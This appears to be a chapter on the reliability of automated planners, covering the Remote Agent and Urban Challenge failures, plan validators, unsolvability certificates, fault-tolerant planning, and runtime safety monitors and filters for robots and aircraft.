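Suppose failures occur at random, on average once in 100 hours. The chance of getting through 300 hours without one is e⁻³, or about 5%. So after 300 hours without a failure, the engineers could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 100 hours, but not that it was much lower. At a rate of one in 100 hours, the chance of a failure in the first 20 hours of flight is 18%.

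The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those in flight. Havelund and colleagues explain that this kind of fault is highly sensitive to the timing of the tasks, which changes with the operating system and whatever else is running. Three hundred hours on a testbed may therefore be very weak evidence of how the software will behave in its first hour on another computer.

In 1997, Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center built a simplified model of part of the executive and used a program called SPIN to check every order in which its tasks could run. They found five errors, one of which followed the same pattern as the error that later stopped the experiment. After the analysis ended, programmers wrote the code that would fail in flight, and nobody repeated the analysis. The group had spent about 12 person-weeks building the model to try out the method, not to approve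 the software.

When the group heard about the failure, they set themselves a test. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines of the executive's code and passed them to a second team without saying where the error might be. The second team found the deadlock over the weekend.

### When the planner really did run out of time

In early 1999, before the Remote Agent's flight, the team found new problems with its planner that led to 22 change requests. In the vast majority of these cases, the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan within its time limit.

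Bernard and colleagues describe the planner as a heuristic search with chronological backtracking. When such a search gets stuck, it goes back to its most recent choice and tries another option, even if a much earlier choice caused the problem. It may then try a huge number of combinations of the later choices, none of which can work. Nayak and colleagues call this thrashing.

Two changes had made it more likely. The team's tests assumed that the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The mission had also asked for a shorter experiment, so the team compressed a six-day scenario into two days. The planner often had to revise its choices in the shorter scenario, but rarely in the longer one, which usually had some spare time between activities.

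The tests also missed some combinations that caused trouble. They covered every pair of values for any two quantities, but one problem depended on three: the time the engine took to start, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the time the probe needed to turn towards the first asteroid. With ten possible values for each, there are 1,000 combinations, and 100 well-chosen tests can cover every pair while leaving the other 900 combinations untested.

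The team then redesigned the scenario to avoid the difficult cases. They worked out 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments. They concluded from the results that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure in case it did.

The cause here was the inference procedure, which the time limit made incomplete. The harm would probably have been small. If a plan failed, the executive tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state while it requested a new one, and a probe cruising between planets can usually wait. But Deep Space One was due to fly past an asteroid that July, and if it had been waiting in a safe state during the flyby, it would have lost those observations for good.

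In flight, the planner found its plans in time, but it alarmed the team early on when telemetry indicated that its search differed from the one they had seen on the ground. The file of asteroid goals on board was different from the test version, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem.

### Two robot cars at an intersection

A car at an intersection has fewer safe ways to wait. In November 2007, the US defence research agency DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on the streets of a former air base in California. Eleven driverless cars shared the course with human drivers. About four and a half hours into the race, Cornell's car, Skynet, and MIT's car, Talos, collided at low speed. Both had only minor scrapes and finished the race.

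The two teams compared their logs and published a joint analysis, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008). In their account, Skynet had arrived first and was having trouble turning onto a larger road.

Skynet's software worked out the edges of its lane by drawing straight lines between GPS points. On a sharp bend, this cut off part of the real lane, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. The planner wouldn't leave the lane, so tiny changes in the sensor readings could make it find no way through, and Skynet braked each time this happened. Then a sensor error produced a false obstacle. It disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the software had classified the lane as blocked, and Skynet backed up.

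Skynet's recovery procedure gradually dropped constraints, first ignoring small obstacles and later the edges of the lane. The planner still found no path, and the procedure didn't allow Skynet to reverse a second time, in case it went back and forth forever. So Skynet waited in the intersection for the problem to clear.

Talos should have been waiting two places behind Skynet. But a bug in the program that drew Talos's map made the lane three metres too wide on the left, and Talos used the extra space to pass the car that DARPA had assigned to follow Skynet. Talos stopped at the line, detected nothing moving, and planned a path that passed Skynet on the left and then turned right close in front of it, so that Talos could enter the next road at the correct angle.

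By coincidence, Skynet's sensor readings had just shifted enough for its planner to find a path, and the car moved off at about 1.5 metres per second. Talos's software classified an object as moving only if its speed was above 3 metres per second, so it treated Skynet as a fixed obstacle and did not predict where it would go.

Talos's planner also tried to keep a safe stop available by building a tree of possible paths in which every branch ended with the car standing still. But it chose these stopping places on the assumption that Skynet would stay where it was. When Skynet moved into the gap, no branch remained that stopped Talos safely within its lane. Just over half a second before the collision, Talos had no valid path, so it fell back on an emergency rule to brake as hard as possible while following the steering of its last plan, which turned right, towards Skynet.

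Skynet didn't react either. Its sideways-facing lasers couldn't measure how fast a neighbouring car was moving, and its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane. Skynet began to track Talos as a moving obstacle only a second before the impact, and there was concrete on Skynet's other side.

### Which part was at fault?

Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors. They don't sort the factors by the parts of a planning system, but a reader can do so from their descriptions.

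| Contributing factor | Where the cause lay |
|---|---|
| Talos's lane was too wide on its map | Domain model, because of a bug |
| Talos couldn't track slow objects | Perception, with a threshold its designers chose deliberately |
| Talos didn't expect a stationary car to move off | Domain model |
| Talos treated the lane's edge as a fixed limit even in an emergency | Deliberate design choice |
| Skynet detected obstacles that weren't there | Perception |
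| Skynet's lane was too narrow | Domain model |
| Skynet made no allowance for a car beside it | Perception, and a rule about which cars to ignore |

None of the seven is a case of unsound search. Talos's plan was correct if Skynet was a fixed obstacle, and Fletcher and colleagues write that it would have worked if Skynet had stayed still. Skynet's reports that there was no path may well have been correct for the narrow lane in its model, though they were wrong about the actual road.

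Skynet's recovery procedure gave up soundness, since a planner that ignores small obstacles can return a path that hits one. Its designers accepted this so that the vehicle wouldn't be stuck for the rest of the race. But the analysis doesn't connect that step with the collision. Talos was a large obstacle, and Skynet overlooked it because of its position.

The case doesn't fit the simple match well. Skynet's planner couldn't find a way forward, which should only make a car less reliable, but Skynet was stuck in an intersection with other cars trying to get past. Talos needed to leave its lane to escape, and its rules didn't allow that. The lane rule usually protects a car from oncoming traffic, but this road was one-way. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that in an emergency a planner should treat staying in its lane as a strong preference and concentrate on avoiding the collision.

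### Why the designers chose the threshold

The 3-metre-per-second threshold was meant to keep Talos from braking for stationary objects that appeared to move. As a car drives past a wall, it sees different parts of the wall, which can make the wall seem to be moving. Talos once mistook a patch of wall behind a gap for an approaching car, and with a lower threshold it would have braked for many such false detections. Skynet's designers had accepted more false detections instead, and one of those detections made their car reverse.

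Before June 2007, Talos's designers had also tried to recognize vehicles explicitly, using software that classified objects by their size and place in the lane. During a test, the software briefly lost track of a car at an intersection. When it detected the car again, it treated the car as a new arrival, and Talos drove off out of turn. The team replaced the categories "vehicle" and "not a vehicle" with "moving" and "static". This fixed the problem but left no category for a car that is standing still and about to move.

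Earlier in the race, Skynet was stopped in the wrong lane after officials paused it. A human driver who had to get past drove onto the kerb to keep well away, although there was enough room on the road. Some of DARPA's drivers couldn't make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels to guess where it would go.

Talos was involved in five of the seven collisions and close calls that Fletcher and colleagues list. In two of them, it tracked the other car as a moving object and didn't touch it. It made an emergency stop when one car turned across its path, and it braked and swerved away from the other. In the remaining three, it treated a slow car as a static obstacle. Two of these ended in collisions, and in the third the other car stopped. Five incidents are too few to prove much alone, but they are consistent with the cause found in the logs.

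### How often does this happen?

The seven incidents happened in a six-hour race with 11 cars. That is at most 66 hours of driving, so there was at least one collision or close call between robots for every nine or ten hours. There would have been more collisions without the officials who could pause a car by radio, since in one of the seven incidents they stopped a car just in time to prevent one. The race was an unusual test because it deliberately brought experimental cars together.

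More recently, the Perseverance rover's scheduler had about one software anomaly per 1,300 runs in its first year of regular use. This rate is not comparable with the earlier figure as a measure of progress, because the earlier figure counts collisions and near misses per hour of driving.

Even for the same program, bug counts can differ widely. Nayak and colleagues report that six months of testing the Remote Agent found more than 800 bugs. Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 in 18 months for the same test campaign. The two groups presumably counted different things.

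None of these figures measures how often a planner's approximations cause harm. Calculating that would require three probabilities: that a plan is wrong, that nothing catches the mistake before the machine acts on it, and that the action then hurts someone or destroys something. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is wrong, one wrong plan in ten goes undetected, and one in 100 of those does serious harm. Then one plan in a million would do serious harm, and a fleet that makes 10,000 plans a day would have one such case about every 100 days.

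An accident record can give at most the product of three rates. A combined rate of one in a million could mean that one plan in ten is wrong but only one wrong plan in 100,000 does harm. A designer deciding whether a shortcut is acceptable needs the separate rates, because how often plans are wrong depends on the planner, how often wrong plans go uncaught depends on the checks around it, and how often uncaught ones do harm depends on where the machine works. If a robot moves from an empty warehouse to a hospital corridor, its plans may be wrong just as often and do far more damage.

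To measure the first number, engineers would have to record every plan, including the harmless ones, and compare each with the domain model. Fletcher and colleagues had detailed logs from both cars, but they were explaining one collision, so they do not report how many wrong plans caused no harm that day.

A long run without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million does serious harm, a firm needs about three million plans in a row that do none, by the same calculation used for the Remote Agent's 300 hours. The firm has to restart the count if it changes the planner in a way that might affect safety, or sends the machines somewhere new.

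## Can checking the output make an unsound planner safe?

If you step through the wrong six-action plan for the parcel problem, you find the mistake at the fifth action, while finding a correct plan may require searching all 18 reachable states. The gap is far wider in larger problems, because the time to check a classical plan grows only polynomially with the length of the plan and the size of the problem, while the time to find one may grow exponentially.

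A designer could therefore let a fast but unsound planner propose plans, and have a second program throw out the wrong ones.

### How a validator works

The second program is a validator. It reads a domain model, a problem and a plan, and then simulates the plan:

1. Set the current state to the starting state.
2. Take the next action. If the current state doesn't meet its requirements, reject the plan and name the action.
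3. Otherwise, change the current state as the model prescribes, and go back to step 2.
4. After the last action, accept the plan if the current state meets the goal, and reject it if not.

VAL, the validator that scored the language models' plans in the comparison with competition winners, also handles plans in which actions take time and overlap. For these plans, it has to check some conditions throughout an action and not only at its start, for example that the gripper stays closed while the robot is driving.

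Checking a plan doesn't require a heuristic or a search for actions, so a validator can be much simpler than a planner, and people can test it more thoroughly. A validator also works with any planner, even one whose inner workings nobody understands.

### After a rejection

Rejecting every plan that fails validation makes the planner and validator together sound with respect to the validator's model, but not complete, as with language models and external verifiers. Rerunning the planner without changing its input may well produce the same plan. CPCES avoids this by adding to its problem the starting state from which the plan failed, and programs built around a language model send the error back to it.

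Another remedy is to generate more than one plan. Suppose the planner that ignores the battery returns every plan that is correct in its model, shortest first. Only one has six actions, and the validator rejects it. Two have seven, because the extra action can only be charging, either before or after the robot puts the parcel down, and both are correct. The planner and validator together always find a plan if one exists, because a model without a battery allows every plan that the full model allows, plus some wrong ones. But if the robot has to come home with a unit of battery left, which is impossible, the planner can keep generating ever longer wrong plans forever.

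A validator that uses the planner's own domain model can't catch that model's errors, such as leaving out the battery. If someone else writes the validator's model, it can catch mistakes that the two models don't share. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, lists related faults in a program and in the test of its results among the main causes of failure in systems of this kind.

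Suppose one plan in 100 is wrong and the validator misses one wrong plan in 100. If its misses are unrelated to the planner's mistakes, one plan in 10,000 is wrong and gets through. If instead half of the planner's mistakes come from errors that its model shares with the validator's, the validator misses those mistakes, and about one plan in 200 is wrong and gets through.

### Proof that there is no plan

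When a planner reports that no plan exists, a validator has nothing to simulate. Users had no choice but to trust such reports blindly, according to Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, who propose that the planner should hand over a certificate for a separate program to check. The certificate describes a set of states with three properties:

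1. The starting state is in the set.
2. No goal state is in the set.
3. No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

A plan would have to begin inside the set and end outside it, but no action leads out of the set, so no plan exists. One of their examples comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Once a box is against an outer wall, the player can push it along the wall but never away from it. If the box's destination is not along that wall, the states with the box at the wall form such a set.

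For the parcel robot that must come home with a unit of battery left, two rules describe a suitable set:

- If the robot is in B, the battery holds at most one unit.
- If the robot is in A and the parcel is in B or C, the battery is empty.

The starting state obeys both rules, and every goal state breaks the second. No action leads from a state that obeys both rules to one that doesn't. Entering B uses a unit of charge, so at most one of the battery's two units is left. Moving on to A uses that one too, so the robot always arrives there with an empty battery. There it can't charge, and can only move the parcel between the floor and the gripper. A program can check this one action at a time, without listing the 36 states or working out that 28 of them obey the rules and that the robot can reach only 18.

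Eriksson and colleagues show that a program can check a certificate in time polynomial in the size of its description, if the description uses one of a few suitable logical formats. Every unsolvable problem has a certificate, because the set of all reachable states qualifies. But the description may be enormous. If every unsolvable problem had a certificate with a short description, every problem in PSPACE would also be in NP, which complexity theorists don't expect.

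A planner that examines every reachable state can collect those states as it searches, but one that discards dead ends never examines the states beyond them. For each dead end, its heuristic therefore has to supply a further set of states that contains the dead end, contains no goal state and can't be left. For example, after a wasted trip to B and back, the parcel robot can only pick up the parcel and put it down again, so those two states form such a set.

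Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to Fast Downward and tested two heuristics, giving the planner 30 minutes and the checking program four hours.

| | First heuristic | Second heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the ordinary planner found unsolvable | 212 | 223 |
| Problems for which it could also produce a certificate | 136 | 191 |
| Certificates the checking program confirmed | 123 | 155 |

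The checking program found no invalid certificate. Some problems have no verified certificate because of limits on time and memory, and for those a user still has to trust the planner's answer. A certificate also inherits any faults in the domain model, such as a charger missing from it.

### Two domain models for one rover

Each flight control computer on the Airbus A320 runs two differently designed programs that do the same job, and cuts off its own output if their results diverge. This comparison doesn't work for planners, because two planners can return very different plans that are both correct.

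LAAS, the Toulouse laboratory whose papers on planners for critical robots appear earlier, instead built a planner with a backup. Powell and colleagues describe a small coordinating program, FTplan, that gets a plan from one planner and switches to a second when it detects an error. Both planners use the same search program, IxTeT, but different domain models. The first model had already guided a real robot and gives positions as coordinates. The second is new and uses only named places, such as the starting point or the site of a photograph.

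The design includes four ways of detecting an error:

- A watchdog timer notices when a planner takes too long.
- A plan analyser checks a finished plan before the robot carries it out.
- A failure detector notices when an action fails.
- A goal checker compares the robot's goals with what it has achieved so far.

The prototype had only three of them. It lacked the plan analyser, whose design Powell and colleagues call a research topic in its own right.

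FTplan may go back to a planner that has failed before, because even a correct plan can fail when the robot meets an unexpected obstacle. A planner with a faulty model may also still do well in situations that the fault doesn't affect. If both planners fail in a row from the same state, FTplan reports to the operator that the mission has failed, so the robot can go into a safe state.

The researchers tested this on a simulated planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter during fixed periods and return to its starting point. There were four missions and four worlds with different obstacles. In the hardest combination, the rover had to visit five sites and send data during four periods, on a field 12 metres square with five long, thin obstacles. A program inserted 28 faults into the first domain model, one at a time. Small differences in timing could change the outcome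 of a run, so the researchers ran each of the 16 combinations three times. The 48 runs for each fault took about 16 hours. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions are too few for statistical conclusions about any one combination.

A mission counts as failed if the rover misses even one goal. By this measure, the reported improvement from the second model is 41% in the three easier worlds and 29% in all four. These seem to be relative reductions, in which case, for every 100 missions that failed without the second model in the easier worlds, 59 would fail with it. The hardest world lowers the overall figure because even a planner without an inserted fault often found no plan there, so the substitute had less chance to help.

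*Fault tolerant planning*, a later article on this work, reports no significant effect on performance. That is plausible, because the second planner does nothing until the first one fails. The larger expense is probably writing and maintaining a second model. Powell and colleagues cite a fault-tolerant program of another kind that cost between 42% and 71% more to develop, from functional specifications to system tests.

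The rover with two models and an inserted fault still did worse than a rover with one model and no fault. FTplan could detect a wrong plan only once the rover had started carrying it out, and by then the rover might have permanently missed a scheduled contact with the orbiter. Powell and colleagues conclude that checking plans before execution could improve the results, but they had not built the analyser intended to do this.

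The FTplan experiment also can't show how often both models would contain the same mistake, because all the faults were put in the first model. Two engineers who learn about a rover from the same manual may well leave out the same thing, and FTplan would then switch from one wrong model to another.

### From checking plans to checking commands

A safety monitor works while the robot moves, and it needs only a few rules about what must never happen, not a model of the whole task. Dependability engineers call the simplest kind a safety bag. It sits between the machine and the program that chooses its actions, and blocks any command that breaks a rule. LAAS put a request checker of this kind into its robots, between the decision-making layers and the functional layer.

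A monitor sometimes has to issue commands as well as block them. A robot rolling towards a staircase needs a command to brake, even if its planner has sent none. The monitor therefore needs a set of interventions and a rule for when to use each one. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers usually choose these rules case by case, and many existing monitors can do little more than cut the power.

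The laboratory's own method, SMOF, derives the rules systematically. Engineers first analyse the hazards and write down conditions that must always hold. A program then identifies the alert states, which the robot must pass through before it can break a condition. It tries combinations of alert states and interventions, and uses a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events, to look for a combination that keeps the robot from ever reaching a catastrophic state but still lets it reach the states it needs for its work. The second requirement excludes rules that prevent catastrophe by never letting the robot move.

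*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) applies the method to a factory robot with an arm on a moving platform. The arm must not be extended while the platform is moving faster than a certain speed. When the monitor could only brake, the rules were safe but too restrictive. Brakes can't keep a folded arm from extending, so the monitor had to hold the platform below the limit even when the arm was folded. If the monitor could also lock the folded arm, it could let the platform drive fast with the arm locked and would need to brake only when the arm is extended.

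Sometimes the program finds no acceptable rules, often because by default it requires that the robot still be able to reach nearly all its safe states. In later versions, engineers can specify which functions the robot must keep. LAAS has used the method on the factory robot, a robot that inspects airport runway lights, and one that feeds livestock.

### A backup that takes over

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the air force had begun to install in these jets in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

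*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. In this design, a primary controller flies or drives the machine, and a monitor hands control to a simple backup controller just before it would be too late to avoid an accident. The primary controller may be a person, a planner or a neural network, because the monitor checks only the machine's state and the command it is about to carry out.

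The rescue of an aircraft after its pilot blacked out shows that the idea works outside the laboratory, on a machine that can't stop in flight and may have only a few seconds left in which to act. A single rescue doesn't show how often such a system would save an aircraft from a faulty planner, or how often it intervenes needlessly.

Runtime assurance appeals to engineers because testing alone can't establish the safety levels they need. Commercial aviation requires that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing with 95% confidence, a firm would need about three billion hours without one, which is more than 300,000 years. If the firm can prove that the monitor and the backup are correct, it doesn't have to prove that the planner is correct, or repeat the proof every time it changes the planner.

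### When does the backup always work?

A monitor that intervenes only when the machine is about to break a rule may act too late, because the machine may already be in an inevitable collision state. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, all the states that break no rule, from the smaller safe set, the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules forever.

A correct monitor permits only states that are not failures and from which at least one possible command leads to a permitted state. Let Ω be the set of permitted states, *F* the set of failures and *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that follows when the machine carries out command *u* in state *x*. The condition is then that Ω and *F* have no state in common and that for every *x* in Ω there is a *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*) is in Ω. A machine that starts in Ω and carries out only such commands stays in Ω after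 any number of commands.

The monitor needs a set of states that the machine can always choose to stay in. A certificate that no plan exists describes a similar set, but one that no action can leave.

As an example, take a robot that drives at 2 metres per second towards a wall 2.8 metres away. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared and receives a new command every half second. The permitted states are those in which it can still stop before the wall. It needs 2 metres to stop now, so its present state is permitted. The monitor works out what each command would lead to half a second later:

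| Command | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up at 1 m/s² | 2.5 | 1.68 | 3.13 | No |
| Keep the same speed | 2.0 | 1.80 | 2.00 | No |
| Brake gently at 0.2 m/s² | 1.9 | 1.83 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Brake fully at 1 m/s² | 1.5 | 1.93 | 1.13 | Yes |

Suppose a robot is heading toward a wall and its planner commands it to keep the same speed. A monitor with a simple backup controller overrides the planner and brakes fully. A more refined monitor, which many engineers call a safety filter, chooses the permitted command closest to the planner's and brakes gently. Both keep the robot from hitting the wall, but the filter gives a smoother ride and leaves the planner more control.

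The permitted states can be worked out by hand for a vehicle braking before a wall, but listing them all may be impossible for an aircraft flying among others. In such cases, designers often prepare a backup manoeuvre and have the monitor simulate it from each new state, in the same way as the planners that keep a safe continuation ready. The monitor permits a command only if the manoeuvre would still work afterwards.

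### Harmless actions that a monitor blocks

A monitor can keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose the parcel robot's monitor enforces the sensible rule that the robot must always have enough charge to reach the charger in C. The robot delivers the parcel, charges and drives to B, where it has one unit left and needs one to get back to C. The last move to A would leave it with none, so the monitor blocks the move. The goal allows the robot to come home with an empty battery, and it could do so harmlessly. But with this monitor, the robot can never finish the task, even if its planner is sound and complete.

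If designers added the rule to the domain model, the planner would correctly report that no plan exists, and the user would at least learn that the rule and the goal are incompatible. Without the rule in the model, the robot may wait in B while the planner repeatedly proposes the same move.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) write in *The Safety Filter* that finding some set of permitted states is rarely difficult, since a robot among fixed obstacles is safe if it never moves. Finding a set large enough to be useful is harder. They mention early self-driving cars that failed to find a safe moment to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the exit instead.

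In principle, the monitor could use the largest possible set, which contains every state from which the machine can stay safe. But to compute this set, a program would have to solve a planning problem for every state, against everything the surroundings might do. Engineers usually settle for a smaller set that they can compute, so the monitor blocks some harmless actions.

### How a monitor can fail

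A monitor enforces only the rules that people thought of. The factory robot's rule about its arm doesn't stop the robot from tilting a box until the contents fall out, and Masson's study of the same robot needed a separate rule for that. Adding rules also makes conflicts more likely. If one rule requires the robot to stop at once and another forbids it to stand in a certain zone, the engineers must decide beforehand which takes priority.

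The monitor also needs accurate information about what is happening. In July 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler and slightly injured him. Masson recounts that the child had fallen over and the robot failed to detect him. A rule about keeping a distance from people would not have helped, because the robot could not apply it to a child it had not detected. Hsu and colleagues note that most research on safe control assumes that the machine has perfect information about its state, and that this is always a simplification.

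A monitor that relies on the planner's own sensors gives less protection than it appears to. In the Urban Challenge collision, a monitor that also classified Skynet as a fixed obstacle would have treated the gap in front of Skynet as free, just as Talos's planner did. A monitor with its own simple sensor, such as a bumper or a short-range laser, avoids that mistake, although it may detect the danger only at the last moment.

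The same collision shows that a backup can itself be unsafe. Talos had an emergency braking rule, but nobody had established that the rule was safe from every state in which the car might need it, and it steered Talos towards Skynet.

A backup can also be safe in the model but unsafe on the real machine. The robot in front of the wall brakes gently, as the table allows, and then has 1.83 metres left at a speed of 1.9 metres per second. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs almost 2.6 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 1 metre per second. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee is invalid if the real machine deviates significantly from the model.

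A designer who expects wet floors can give the monitor the lower braking figure from the start. The robot would then have had to slow down earlier, since at 2 metres per second it needs almost 2.9 metres to stop on a wet floor. On a dry floor, this monitor blocks some harmless commands.

The same method works for most approximations inside a checker. A monitor that tests only the state at the end of each time step, for example, may miss a collision in between. Engineers can't remove all such errors, but they can often design the checker to reject some safe actions and never accept an unsafe one. This requires a known limit on the size of the error, which engineers usually don't have for a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe.

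The planner's quality matters even with a good monitor. Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. If the monitor fails once in every 10,000 dangerous situations, a planner that causes a dangerous situation on one trip in 1,000 will have an accident about once in ten million trips. A planner that causes one on every tenth trip will have an accident about once in 100,000 trips.

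### Settling for a small chance of failure

Hsu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee for machines in an uncertain world. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance up to some limit, for example every floor on which the brakes can slow the machine by at least 0.7 metres per second squared. It holds regardless of how often each kind of floor occurs, but it doesn't cover floors more slippery than the limit.

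Under a probabilistic guarantee, the machine will avoid failure with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is a small number that the designer chooses. If very slippery floors are rare enough, the monitor then doesn't have to restrict the robot much to account for them. But the machine may fail even when all the assumptions are true.

The strength of the guarantee *δ* gives depends on the period it covers. If each command has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, the robot receives 7,200 commands an hour, and the failures are independent, then the chance of at least one failure in an hour is 51%. To keep the risk for the whole hour below 1%, the designer can limit the risk for each command to about one in 720,000. That limit is sufficient even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances.

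The designer also has to know the probabilities. Calculations of this kind usually assume that each disturbance comes from a known distribution and is independent of the one before. Wet floors don't fit that assumption, and neither did the defective gripper that failed with the heavy ball every time. If one building in 1,000 has a wet floor, a robot chosen at random may have a one in 1,000 chance of failing to stop in time. But the robots in dry buildings will hardly ever fail, and the robot in the wet building may fail every time it brakes near a wall.

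Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable when uncertainty is high and stakes are low, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that may occasionally bump into something. They are more sceptical about self-driving cars, because many of the most dangerous situations are very rare and may barely affect an average. If one trip in a million takes a robot past a child who has fallen over, and the robot drives into the child every time, it still meets a limit of one failure in a million trips.
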